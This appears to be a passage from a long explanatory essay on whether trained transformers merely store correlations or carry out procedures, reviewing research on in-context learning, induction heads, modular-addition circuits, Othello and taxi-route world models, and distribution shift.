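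A different prior gives a different Bayesian answer. Suppose every training prompt had a slope of either 1 or 2, equally often. Slope 1 is off by 1 on both outputs, so its squared errors total 2. Slope 2 is off by 1 on only the second output, so its total is 1. Each slope's weight is proportional to exp(−total/(2 × 0.25)), so slope 1 gets 12% and slope 2 gets 88%. The weighted average slope is 1.88.

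Gradient descent is another option. If the slope starts at zero and the step size is 0.2, one step to reduce half the mean squared error gives a slope of 0.8. Further steps give 1.2, then 1.4, approaching the least-squares slope of 1.6.

| Procedure | Slope | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.60 | 4.80 |
| Ridge regression (any slope possible) | 1.52 | 4.57 |
| Bayesian average of slopes 1 and 2 | 1.88 | 5.64 |
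| One step of gradient descent | 0.80 | 2.40 |

Researchers can compare a transformer's predictions with those of each procedure over many prompts. Whichever procedure it resembles, the transformer has to work out the slope while processing the prompt. The survey *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model that does ridge regression in context computes an estimator inside its activations rather than just applying a fixed linear predictor.

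### What attention can compute

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. Starting from zero weights, a step of size η on n examples changes the prediction for a new input x to

(η/n) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

In the example this is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 3 × 6) = 2.4, as in the table. The formula has the form of attention, with the new input as the query, the example inputs as keys and their outputs as values. It leaves out the exponential and rescaling of ordinary attention, so von Oswald and colleagues call it *linear* attention. More layers can carry out more steps.

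Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. It performed as well as one step of gradient descent with the best step size, and its weights matched the ones they had constructed. Deeper networks improved on plain gradient descent by also correcting for the curvature of the loss. They expected these findings to explain only part of how in-context learning works.

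It is much less clear that ordinary transformers learn to do the same. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that proving suitable parameter values exist doesn't show that training will find them. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method instead of gradient descent. The 2026 review *High-Dimensional Statistics* still describes the idea that each layer performs one gradient step as debated. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the least-squares answer directly, without gradient descent. It also says the experimental evidence that transformers learn to perform gradient descent is unclear.

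*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that, besides least squares, transformers can run ridge regression, the Lasso and logistic regression on the examples in a prompt, and can choose between methods. In one construction, the transformer fits several ridge regressions with different penalties to some of the examples, tests them on the rest, and uses the one with the smallest error. In another, it uses a summary of the outputs to decide whether the task is regression or classification.

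The proofs use a modified form of attention and weights chosen by hand, but Bai and colleagues also trained standard transformers. They gave one transformer regression problems at two noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. With 20 examples, it came close to the lowest possible error at both levels. Ridge regression couldn't do this with any single penalty, because noisier data call for a larger one. Bai and colleagues add that a statistician's work also includes inference, measuring uncertainty and theoretical analysis, none of which they tested.

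### Recognising an old task or learning a new one

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer an account that doesn't depend on attention. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which affects all of its text. Predicting the next token well therefore requires working out the concept from the text so far:

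p(next token | prompt) = Σ p(next token | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was" raises the probability of a concept in which a nationality follows each name. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 against that concept at first, but each example is four times as probable under it as under the alternatives. After five examples, the odds are 1,024 to 100 in its favour, a probability of about 91%.

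Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, this kind of inference gives the best possible predictions, even though a prompt that lists unrelated people is an unusual document. They assumed that the network matches the distribution of its training text exactly, and that the prompt's concept is one of those that generated that text. In their experiments on artificial documents, both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned from prompts. Larger models did so more accurately than smaller ones with the same training loss, which a theory based only on the training distribution can't explain.

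The theory also predicts what happens on tasks that were missing from training. If every training prompt has a slope of 1 or 2, the predictor with the lowest training loss uses the Bayesian average of those two slopes. Given examples with a slope of −1, it would still use a slope between 1 and 2.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this by varying the number of different functions in training. Each function had eight weights, and each prompt had up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 functions, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian average over those functions and did badly on new ones. With many more, it came close to ridge regression, which works for any function. They found the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. More training prompts per function brought the transformer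 closer to the Bayesian average below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it.

Ridge regression has a slightly higher training loss than that Bayesian average, so the transformer learned new tasks only because it didn't find the best solution to its training problem. Raventós and colleagues therefore call its behaviour non-Bayesian. Similarly, diffusion models produce new pictures because they don't minimise their training loss perfectly.

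Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, disagree with the label. They describe the transformer as a mixture of two Bayesian predictors. The memorising one averages over the tasks in training, and the generalising one allows for every task from the same source. The share of each depends on

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and ΔK measures how much more complex it is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data. The memorising predictor must store every training task, so its complexity grows with their number. Early in training, complexity dominates and the transformer generalises. Later, the difference in loss can outweigh it. If α were 0.5, quadrupling the training would double the weight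 on the loss.

They fitted only three numbers: α, γ and an exponent inside ΔK. With these, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformer's predictions on linear regression, including under training conditions they had not used for fitting. They also found that transformers trained on many different tasks still drift slowly towards memorising, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had reported.

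Wurgaft and colleagues argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. This answer is informative because their three fitted numbers leave little room to choose the assumptions separately for each result. However, their theory assumes that neural networks prefer simple solutions and doesn't derive this preference, a gap it shares with Wilson's account of generalisation.

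### Are large language models Bayesian?

Large language models can do regression from a prompt without special training. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave examples of new functions to models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression, a Bayesian method, and well below those of copying the most similar example. However, *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cautions that good average loss alone is not enough to infer Bayesian behaviour.

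Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that every Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a coin has come up heads in 3 of 8 tosses. Under a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.4. Now let the predictor generate toss 9 itself and treat it as data. After heads, which has probability 0.4, its prediction for toss 10 is 5/11. After tails, it is 4/11. The average is

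0.4 × 5/11 + 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.4

so the prediction hasn't changed on average. This is the *martingale property*. A predictor without it can change its mind systematically by generating its own data, which contain no new information.

Falck and colleagues gave several models 50 coin tosses and had them generate more. Most models passed the test over 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common over 100. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that small errors build up over long runs. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100. The failures on normally distributed numbers are stronger evidence because they appeared in a shorter run, of 50 numbers generated after 100 observations. Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 clearly failed this test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed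 when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases.

These models are now old, and the tests were small and artificial. The tests still rule out exact Bayesian inference for these models, and few people now defend that explanation. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that changing the order of examples can change a model's predictions, which cannot happen under exact Bayesian inference when order carries no information. It argues that a model's total loss over a sequence can still stay close to that of a Bayesian predictor.

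Gradient descent hasn't proved a better description of in-context learning in large models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with actual gradient descent on the same examples. The two differed in how much the order of the examples mattered and in how they changed the model's output probabilities.

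### Heads that copy and heads that carry the task

Researchers can also look inside a language model for the parts that use the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, an *induction head* makes B more probable the next time A appears.

This normally takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a model splits "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys". The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "leys" indicates that it came after "urs". When "urs" appears again, the later head, called the induction head, attends to that "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so it isn't a table of word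 frequencies. It can also make predictions worse. The opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at token 500 of a text than at token 50. This gain rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor the gain, but when Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer could form induction heads, the gain appeared there too.

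Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain. Olsson and colleagues did not run this experiment on their largest models, so the evidence there was correlational. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain some of the timing in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length.

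Learning to translate from three examples is different from continuing a repeated phrase. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads that seem to carry information about the task itself. To test a head, researchers average its output over many prompts that pair countries with their capitals, then insert the average into a prompt with shuffled answers. If the model becomes more likely to give the right capital, the head must carry information about the task.

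Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed in place. But in all but the smallest models, induction heads mattered more for how much prediction improved between tokens 50 and 500. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both accuracy on tasks with examples and better prediction later in a text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division between the heads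 in three more models.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, but none changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that learning to copy helps the model develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism. It is still unclear how a large model computes the function vector from the examples. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that deep transformers infer the task layer by layer, using a wider range of procedures than gradient descent or copying.

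### Doing statistics and being statistics

A model can do statistics without being merely statistics, just as a spreadsheet can compute a regression without being one. The claim that a model is a product of statistical estimation is based on how it was trained, and would be equally true of a transformer that had learned to sort lists.

In-context learning gives some support to the claim that statistical theory explains transformers. The theory identifies the best predictor for a known mix of tasks, and small transformers often come close to it. But when Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on a long but finite list of tasks, theory based on the training loss alone was wrong about which predictor they would learn. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected the prediction by adding a preference for simplicity, whose strength they had to measure on trained transformers.

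The correlation claim is the weakest, at least for transformers trained on regression. The −0.488 in Efron's regression is a stored parameter that summarises his data. Garg and colleagues' transformer has no stored copy of the 20 weights it needs for a new function, so it has to compute them from the prompt. A record of correlations in the training data couldn't supply them. For large language models, the evidence is less direct. They predict new functions about as well as good statistical methods do, and some of their attention heads carry information about the task, but nobody has yet identified the procedure that connects this information to the predictions.

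## Do trained transformers store correlations or carry out procedures?

People who make the correlation claim usually mean models trained on much of the internet, whose computed answers are hard to tell from remembered ones. Researchers have therefore built small artificial worlds, such as board games and street maps, in which they know exactly what a network would have to compute. They then look inside the trained network to see whether it does.

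### Parrots and grape juice

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, contains the best-known version of the correlation claim. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data based on how likely the words are to occur together, not on what they mean. A year earlier, Bender and Alexander Koller had used a thought experiment about an octopus tapping an undersea cable to argue that meaning connects words to something outside language, so no system could learn it from text alone.

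In *Statistics versus Understanding*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses AI systems' mistakes to argue that they rely on statistics rather than understanding. He and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. Marcus presumes that words like "thirsty" and "absentmindedly" made a death statistically likely, although grape juice is harmless. He also notes that image generators tended to show someone drawing with the right hand when asked for the left, and mentions watch faces, which are nearly always set to ten past ten in advertisements.

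In each case the system gave the common answer instead of the correct one, as the correlation claim predicts. But these mistakes come from GPT-3 and image generators that are now old, and Marcus admits that the generators sometimes got the hand right. A mistake also doesn't prove that a system lacks the right procedure, just as a child who writes 7 × 8 = 54 may still know how to multiply.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ask whether a model has memorised "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the data. This version of the question is easier to test because researchers who design that process themselves know what to look for.

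### From how it was trained to what it contains

Such tests are necessary because we can't infer that a network contains only statistics from the fact that training rewards it only for matching the statistics of its data. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of inference the *redescription fallacy*. Someone describes a system in deflating terms, such as "next-token prediction" or "linear algebra", and concludes that it can't have some more impressive capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings.

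The argument would work if there were also evidence that nothing fitting the deflating description could have the capacity. Millière and Buckner think that a model's design, size, objective and training data are often not enough to settle such questions, and that researchers also have to study what the trained model does and how. Rejecting the argument as it stands does not show that the correlation claim is false, since a particular network may still contain only correlations.

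In *The New Associationism* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild accepts the premise of the shortcut but rejects its conclusion. Associationists held that people and animals learn by gradually strengthening links between things that occur together, as Pavlov's dog did with the bell and the food. Rothschild argues that deep learning partly vindicates them, because one simple rule, making small adjustments to reduce errors, works for language, pictures and games. But he says that what this training produces "is not itself associationist", because a trained model working through a problem looks much more like someone reasoning than like a conditioned animal. He also credits much of the success to network designs that no associationist had imagined.

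The psychologist Alison Gopnik defends a view closer to the correlation claim. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), she, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare language models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out. They think it is a mistake to treat them as agents that investigate the world. In an earlier study with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, Gopnik asked children and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler has more in common with a compass, but tracing the round base of a teapot works. The 2023 models did worse than the children at finding such new uses for objects.

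Gopnik's view is mainly about where a model's knowledge comes from. A library contains recipes and proofs as well as facts, so a model that had learned the contents of one could contain procedures too. Finding procedures inside a network would therefore contradict the correlation claim but not her view.

A model's good behaviour is weak evidence of whether it stores correlations or carries out procedures. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

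### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete account of how a trained transformer works. They trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is known as *grokking*.

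The network had learned to add by rotating. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it places each number n on a circle at an angle of 360° × kn/113. It then adds the angles of the two inputs, A and B, using the school formula

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the matching formula for sines. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 when c is correct.

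Take 50 + 80. The total is 130, which is 17 on the 113-hour clock. When k is 14, 50 sits at 70° and 80 at 328°. The angles add up to 398°, or 38° after a full turn, and 17 sits at 38° too. Unfortunately, 25 is only 3° further back, so this circle hardly separates the two answers. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores for 17 and three wrong answers are:

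| Frequency | 17 | 18 | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, so 17 wins easily.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the computation, a stricter test than most explanations of neural networks have passed. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output. It fell by 70% when they kept only those five, so the parts their account left out were mostly noise.

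This network refutes the claim that training on examples can only produce a store of correlations. It was trained to minimise cross-entropy, like any classifier, and it learned a method that works for sums that were not in its training data. It also shows why one can't infer what a network has learned from how it was trained. After 1,400 passes it relied on memorised answers, and by 14,000 it had replaced them with rotation, although the data, the objective and the perfect score on the training sums were the same at both points.

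The network gradually replaced memorisation with the rotation method. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Accuracy improved suddenly when the network lost the memorised answers. Weight decay encouraged this loss because memorisation needed larger weights. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the sudden improvement never happened.

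Other networks solve the same task differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) mentions a second algorithm, nicknamed "pizza" (the one just described is the "clock"), and notes that a network can run several algorithms in parallel. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez in which transformers doing ordinary addition of long numbers handled each digit in a separate stream. The engineer's imaginary network, with one part for adding digits and another for carrying, was therefore plausible.

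### A board that nobody described

Othello is a game on an eight-by-eight board in which a player captures the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 and D6, with no mention of a board, colours or rules. The move the network ranked most likely to come next was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

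They then looked for the board with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's internal vectors. Its error rate in identifying what was on each square was 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The untrained network serves as a baseline because a probe can recover a good deal from any network that passes on its input. A powerful probe might also work out part of the answer itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this concern by using the simplest kind of probe. It was right 99.6% of the time when identifying whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

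Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the internal vectors so that one disc appeared to have the other colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edit worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which makes it hard to attribute the result to memorized games. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer.

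The network uses a representation of the board, but it also has other ways to choose moves. In late-game positions, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most squares are full by then, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, so both mechanisms seem to have been at work. Such edits therefore can't show that the representation is the only thing affecting the output.

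The result holds for several types of model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, on Othello and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

### Keeping track of what is hidden

The moves so far determine a board position, but text usually leaves its reader uncertain about the state of the process that produced it. The best possible predictor must therefore assign a probability to each hidden state the process could be in, and update these probabilities with every new token. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, by Adam Shai and colleagues, tests whether transformers do this.

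One of their examples is a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random, where the third digit is a coin toss. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point could be in any of these situations:

| Digits so far | Possible next step in the pattern | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | the 0, the 1 or the coin toss, equally likely | 50% |
| 1, 0 | the 0 or the 1, equally likely | 50% |
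| 0, 1 | certainly the coin toss | 50% |

A network that stored only the odds of the next digit would not need to distinguish the three rows, but the rows give different odds for the digits after it. In the last row, for instance, 0 and then 1 must follow the coin toss.

Shai and colleagues ran this test on a harder source, in which every third digit depends on the two random digits before it. There are 36 states of belief, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. The distances between the network's internal vectors closely matched the distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched the distances between next-digit predictions much less well (0.31). The researchers could read the beliefs only by combining all the layers, perhaps because the last layer needs only the information that predicts the next digit. For another source, where the theory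 predicts that the beliefs form a fractal, the same fractal appeared inside the network.

This evidence comes from a probe, so it is weaker than the Othello edits as evidence that the network uses what the researchers found. It still poses a difficulty for the correlation claim, because training scored each prediction only on the next digit, yet the network kept information beyond that digit. Bayes' rule prescribes keeping this information, so the result is also a success for statistical theory.

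### A bag of heuristics

Large language models can do arithmetic without special training, and their methods look less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, ranging from 6 to 70 billion parameters, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced parts of the computation for one problem with the corresponding parts from another to see which replacements changed the answer. In Llama3-8B, their main example, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, about 200 artificial neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

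Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. If one favours 150 to 180, another 140 to 165, and a third numbers ending in 8, only 158 satisfies all three. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. They included only problems that the models got right, so the heuristics explain correct answers.

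This is the best evidence here for something like the correlation claim in real language models, but it doesn't quite support the claim as Bender or Marcus would put it. A neuron that detects differences between 150 and 180 has to respond to pairs of numbers as dissimilar as 226 and 68 or 900 and 740, so it is not recording which words tend to follow which.

The rotating network also adds up several partial scores, none of which is decisive alone, so the contrast with it is smaller than it looks. But all five of its scores come from one formula that holds for every pair of numbers on the clock, while a collection of separate ranges and endings needs new rules for new numbers. A procedure therefore differs from a bag of heuristics partly in how much each rule covers.

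In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a mixture of stored correlations and procedures in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model, used it to trace which internal features influenced which, and tested the results by changing features in the original. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in quite different texts, including a list of references in which the model had to predict a year. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, not these two paths.

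When Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before those for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. A list of which words occur together would have no intermediate step to replace. But a direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model was both reasoning in two steps and using an association. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

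### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues provide the strongest case against inferring too much from good predictions. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "north, east, south-west", each starting with an origin and a destination. They trained some transformers on shortest routes and another on random walks. All predicted legal turns nearly 100% of the time. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

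Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated routes to the same place as equivalent. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, they should allow the same continuations. On this *compression* test, where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. When they drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors gave a much more accurate map, so occasional errors could not explain the result.

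In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk network contained a good map. They could read the taxi's current position from the network's internal vectors with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. The network also used this information. When they changed the vectors to represent a different intersection, one move from the taxi's goal, the network chose the right move from there in 93% of 200 tests. When they changed the vectors to represent a random intersection instead, it chose that move only 8% of the time.

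Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to interference. The network represents about 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap. The signal for the current position becomes weak on a long ride when the destination is still far away, a situation that is rare in training. The signal for another intersection can then exceed it, and the network makes a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the current one. They examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the compression test. In every pair, the network had placed both routes at the correct intersection, and the errors came later in the ride.

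Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. That is good evidence for Beckmann and colleagues' explanation, though the score is still well short of 1. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as having a map. Vafa and colleagues' definition requires every route to be right, so a network that contains an accurate map but sometimes makes mistakes using it doesn't qualify. That is the sensible definition for someone relying on the directions. But the correlation claim is about what the network contains, and Beckmann and colleagues have the better evidence on that question.

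They don't rescue the networks trained on shortest routes:

| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes when 75% of turns are random detours | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read reliably | 12.7% | 99.6% |

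Vafa and colleagues' own probe had found the right intersection in 91% of cases, even for the shortest-route network. The stricter test, which counts how many intersections a simpler method can identify at least 90% of the time, produces very different results. A high score from a single probe is therefore not enough to show that a network has a map.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler predicted the planets' positions accurately by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would learn a description of orbits like Kepler's or laws like Newton's. They trained it on simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits well, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further on a small set of examples showing the force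 on a planet at each point. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed only a few examples, because the force depends on masses and positions in a simple way.

Its predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that reproduced them, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and different laws for different sets of solar systems. Rothschild likewise accepts that today's networks don't recover Newton's laws from examples of objects obeying them.

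The experiment is good evidence that this network had not found Newton's laws, but weaker evidence that it had found only correlations. Kepler's ellipses are a general method for predicting orbits, but they would fail the same test because they contain no forces. The strange formulas also describe the network after its extra training, so they reflect both what it had learned before and how it adapted.

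Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few labelled games, and checked whether different games leading to the same position got the same label. The networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves instead of by the board. This is compatible with the earlier edits, which showed that such a network uses the board to choose moves, because a network can rely on a representation for one task and make little use of it when learning another. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and colleagues, which similarly found that language models sometimes form a representation from their prompt and then fail to use it.

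### Why the answer depends on the data

The taxi networks were all transformers trained to predict the next turn, so neither the design nor the objective can explain why one had a map and the others didn't. The most likely reason is that they were trained on different routes. On a shortest route, heading roughly towards the destination is usually right, and Beckmann and colleagues found that the shortest-route networks represented that direction. A random walk is harder to predict this way because the taxi often turns away from its destination. Predicting which turns are possible then requires information about where the taxi is.

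Othello shows the same pattern. Networks trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' tests, while one trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. Experts' games cover only a small part of what the rules allow, so a network can predict their moves from habits of good play without learning the rules.

The amount of data might instead explain the difference. The random datasets were much larger, with 20 million random Othello games compared with about 140,000 championship games, and 91 million random walks compared with 2.9 million shortest routes. But quantity alone seems unlikely to explain the difference for taxis. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on 31 million routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and its compression score was 0.05, lower than that of the network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes.

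What researchers find inside a network can depend as much on when they look as on which network they examine. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk network through its training. It learned which turns were legal and which direction the destination was in before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. A researcher who examined it at that stage would have found useful heuristics but no usable map.

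## Does fitting the data determine how a model behaves?

The taxi network trained on shortest routes did well on new pairs of places but mostly failed when researchers forced a few random detours on it. Both tests used new rides, but only those in the first came from the same source as the training rides.

### One source for past and future data

Held-out tests and generalisation bounds both assume that every example, past or future, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 10,000 new photographs. If the assumption holds, its true error rate is very probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, and we can calculate that range without knowing what the distribution is or how the classifier works.

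However, that figure is an average over the distribution. Suppose 99% of the photographs show daylight scenes, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 1% show night scenes, with an error rate of 50.5%. The average is 1%, but someone who takes half her photographs at night will see an error rate of 25.5%.

In his lecture slides *Intelligence artificielle*, Léon Bottou argues that this way of evaluating models drove machine learning for two or three decades but no longer fits what the field does. Developers now routinely train a network on one task, copy its features and train it further on another task, which can be quite different. This is called *transfer*. For example, to recognise people without a large database of labelled faces, one can first train a network to tell whether two pictures show the same person. Photographs and videos can supply the training pairs, since two faces in one photograph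 usually belong to different people and faces in successive video frames often belong to the same person.

The source of the data can also change, either by itself, which is called *distribution shift*, or because somebody acts, which is called an *intervention*. If a hospital treats babies differently because of a model's predictions, its old records no longer describe the babies who arrive next. Bottou treats interventions as a separate problem because knowing something about what changed may make it possible to predict the new distribution from the old one.

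### Coloured digits

Bottou illustrates the problem with an experiment that he, Martin Arjovsky and two colleagues carried out in 2019. A network had to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone could predict at most 75% of them. They then coloured each digit red or green, so that colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in the other and only 10% in the final test.

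| Method | Colours as in training | Colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone (best possible) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 84.3% | 10.1% |
| Training that seeks stable features | 70.8% | 66.9% |

The ordinary network scored almost exactly what it would have scored by using colour alone. In the pooled training data, colour predicts the correct label 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so the best guess follows colour whenever the two disagree. This wasn't overfitting, and more data from the same source would not have changed the best guess.

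The alternative, *invariant risk minimisation*, adds a penalty when the best way of predicting the label from the network's features differs between the two training sets. Colour incurs the penalty because it was 90% reliable in one set and 80% in the other, while shape was equally reliable in both. The method is therefore somewhat less accurate under familiar conditions but much more accurate when the colours reverse. It requires a record of which set each example came from, which ordinary training on pooled data discards.

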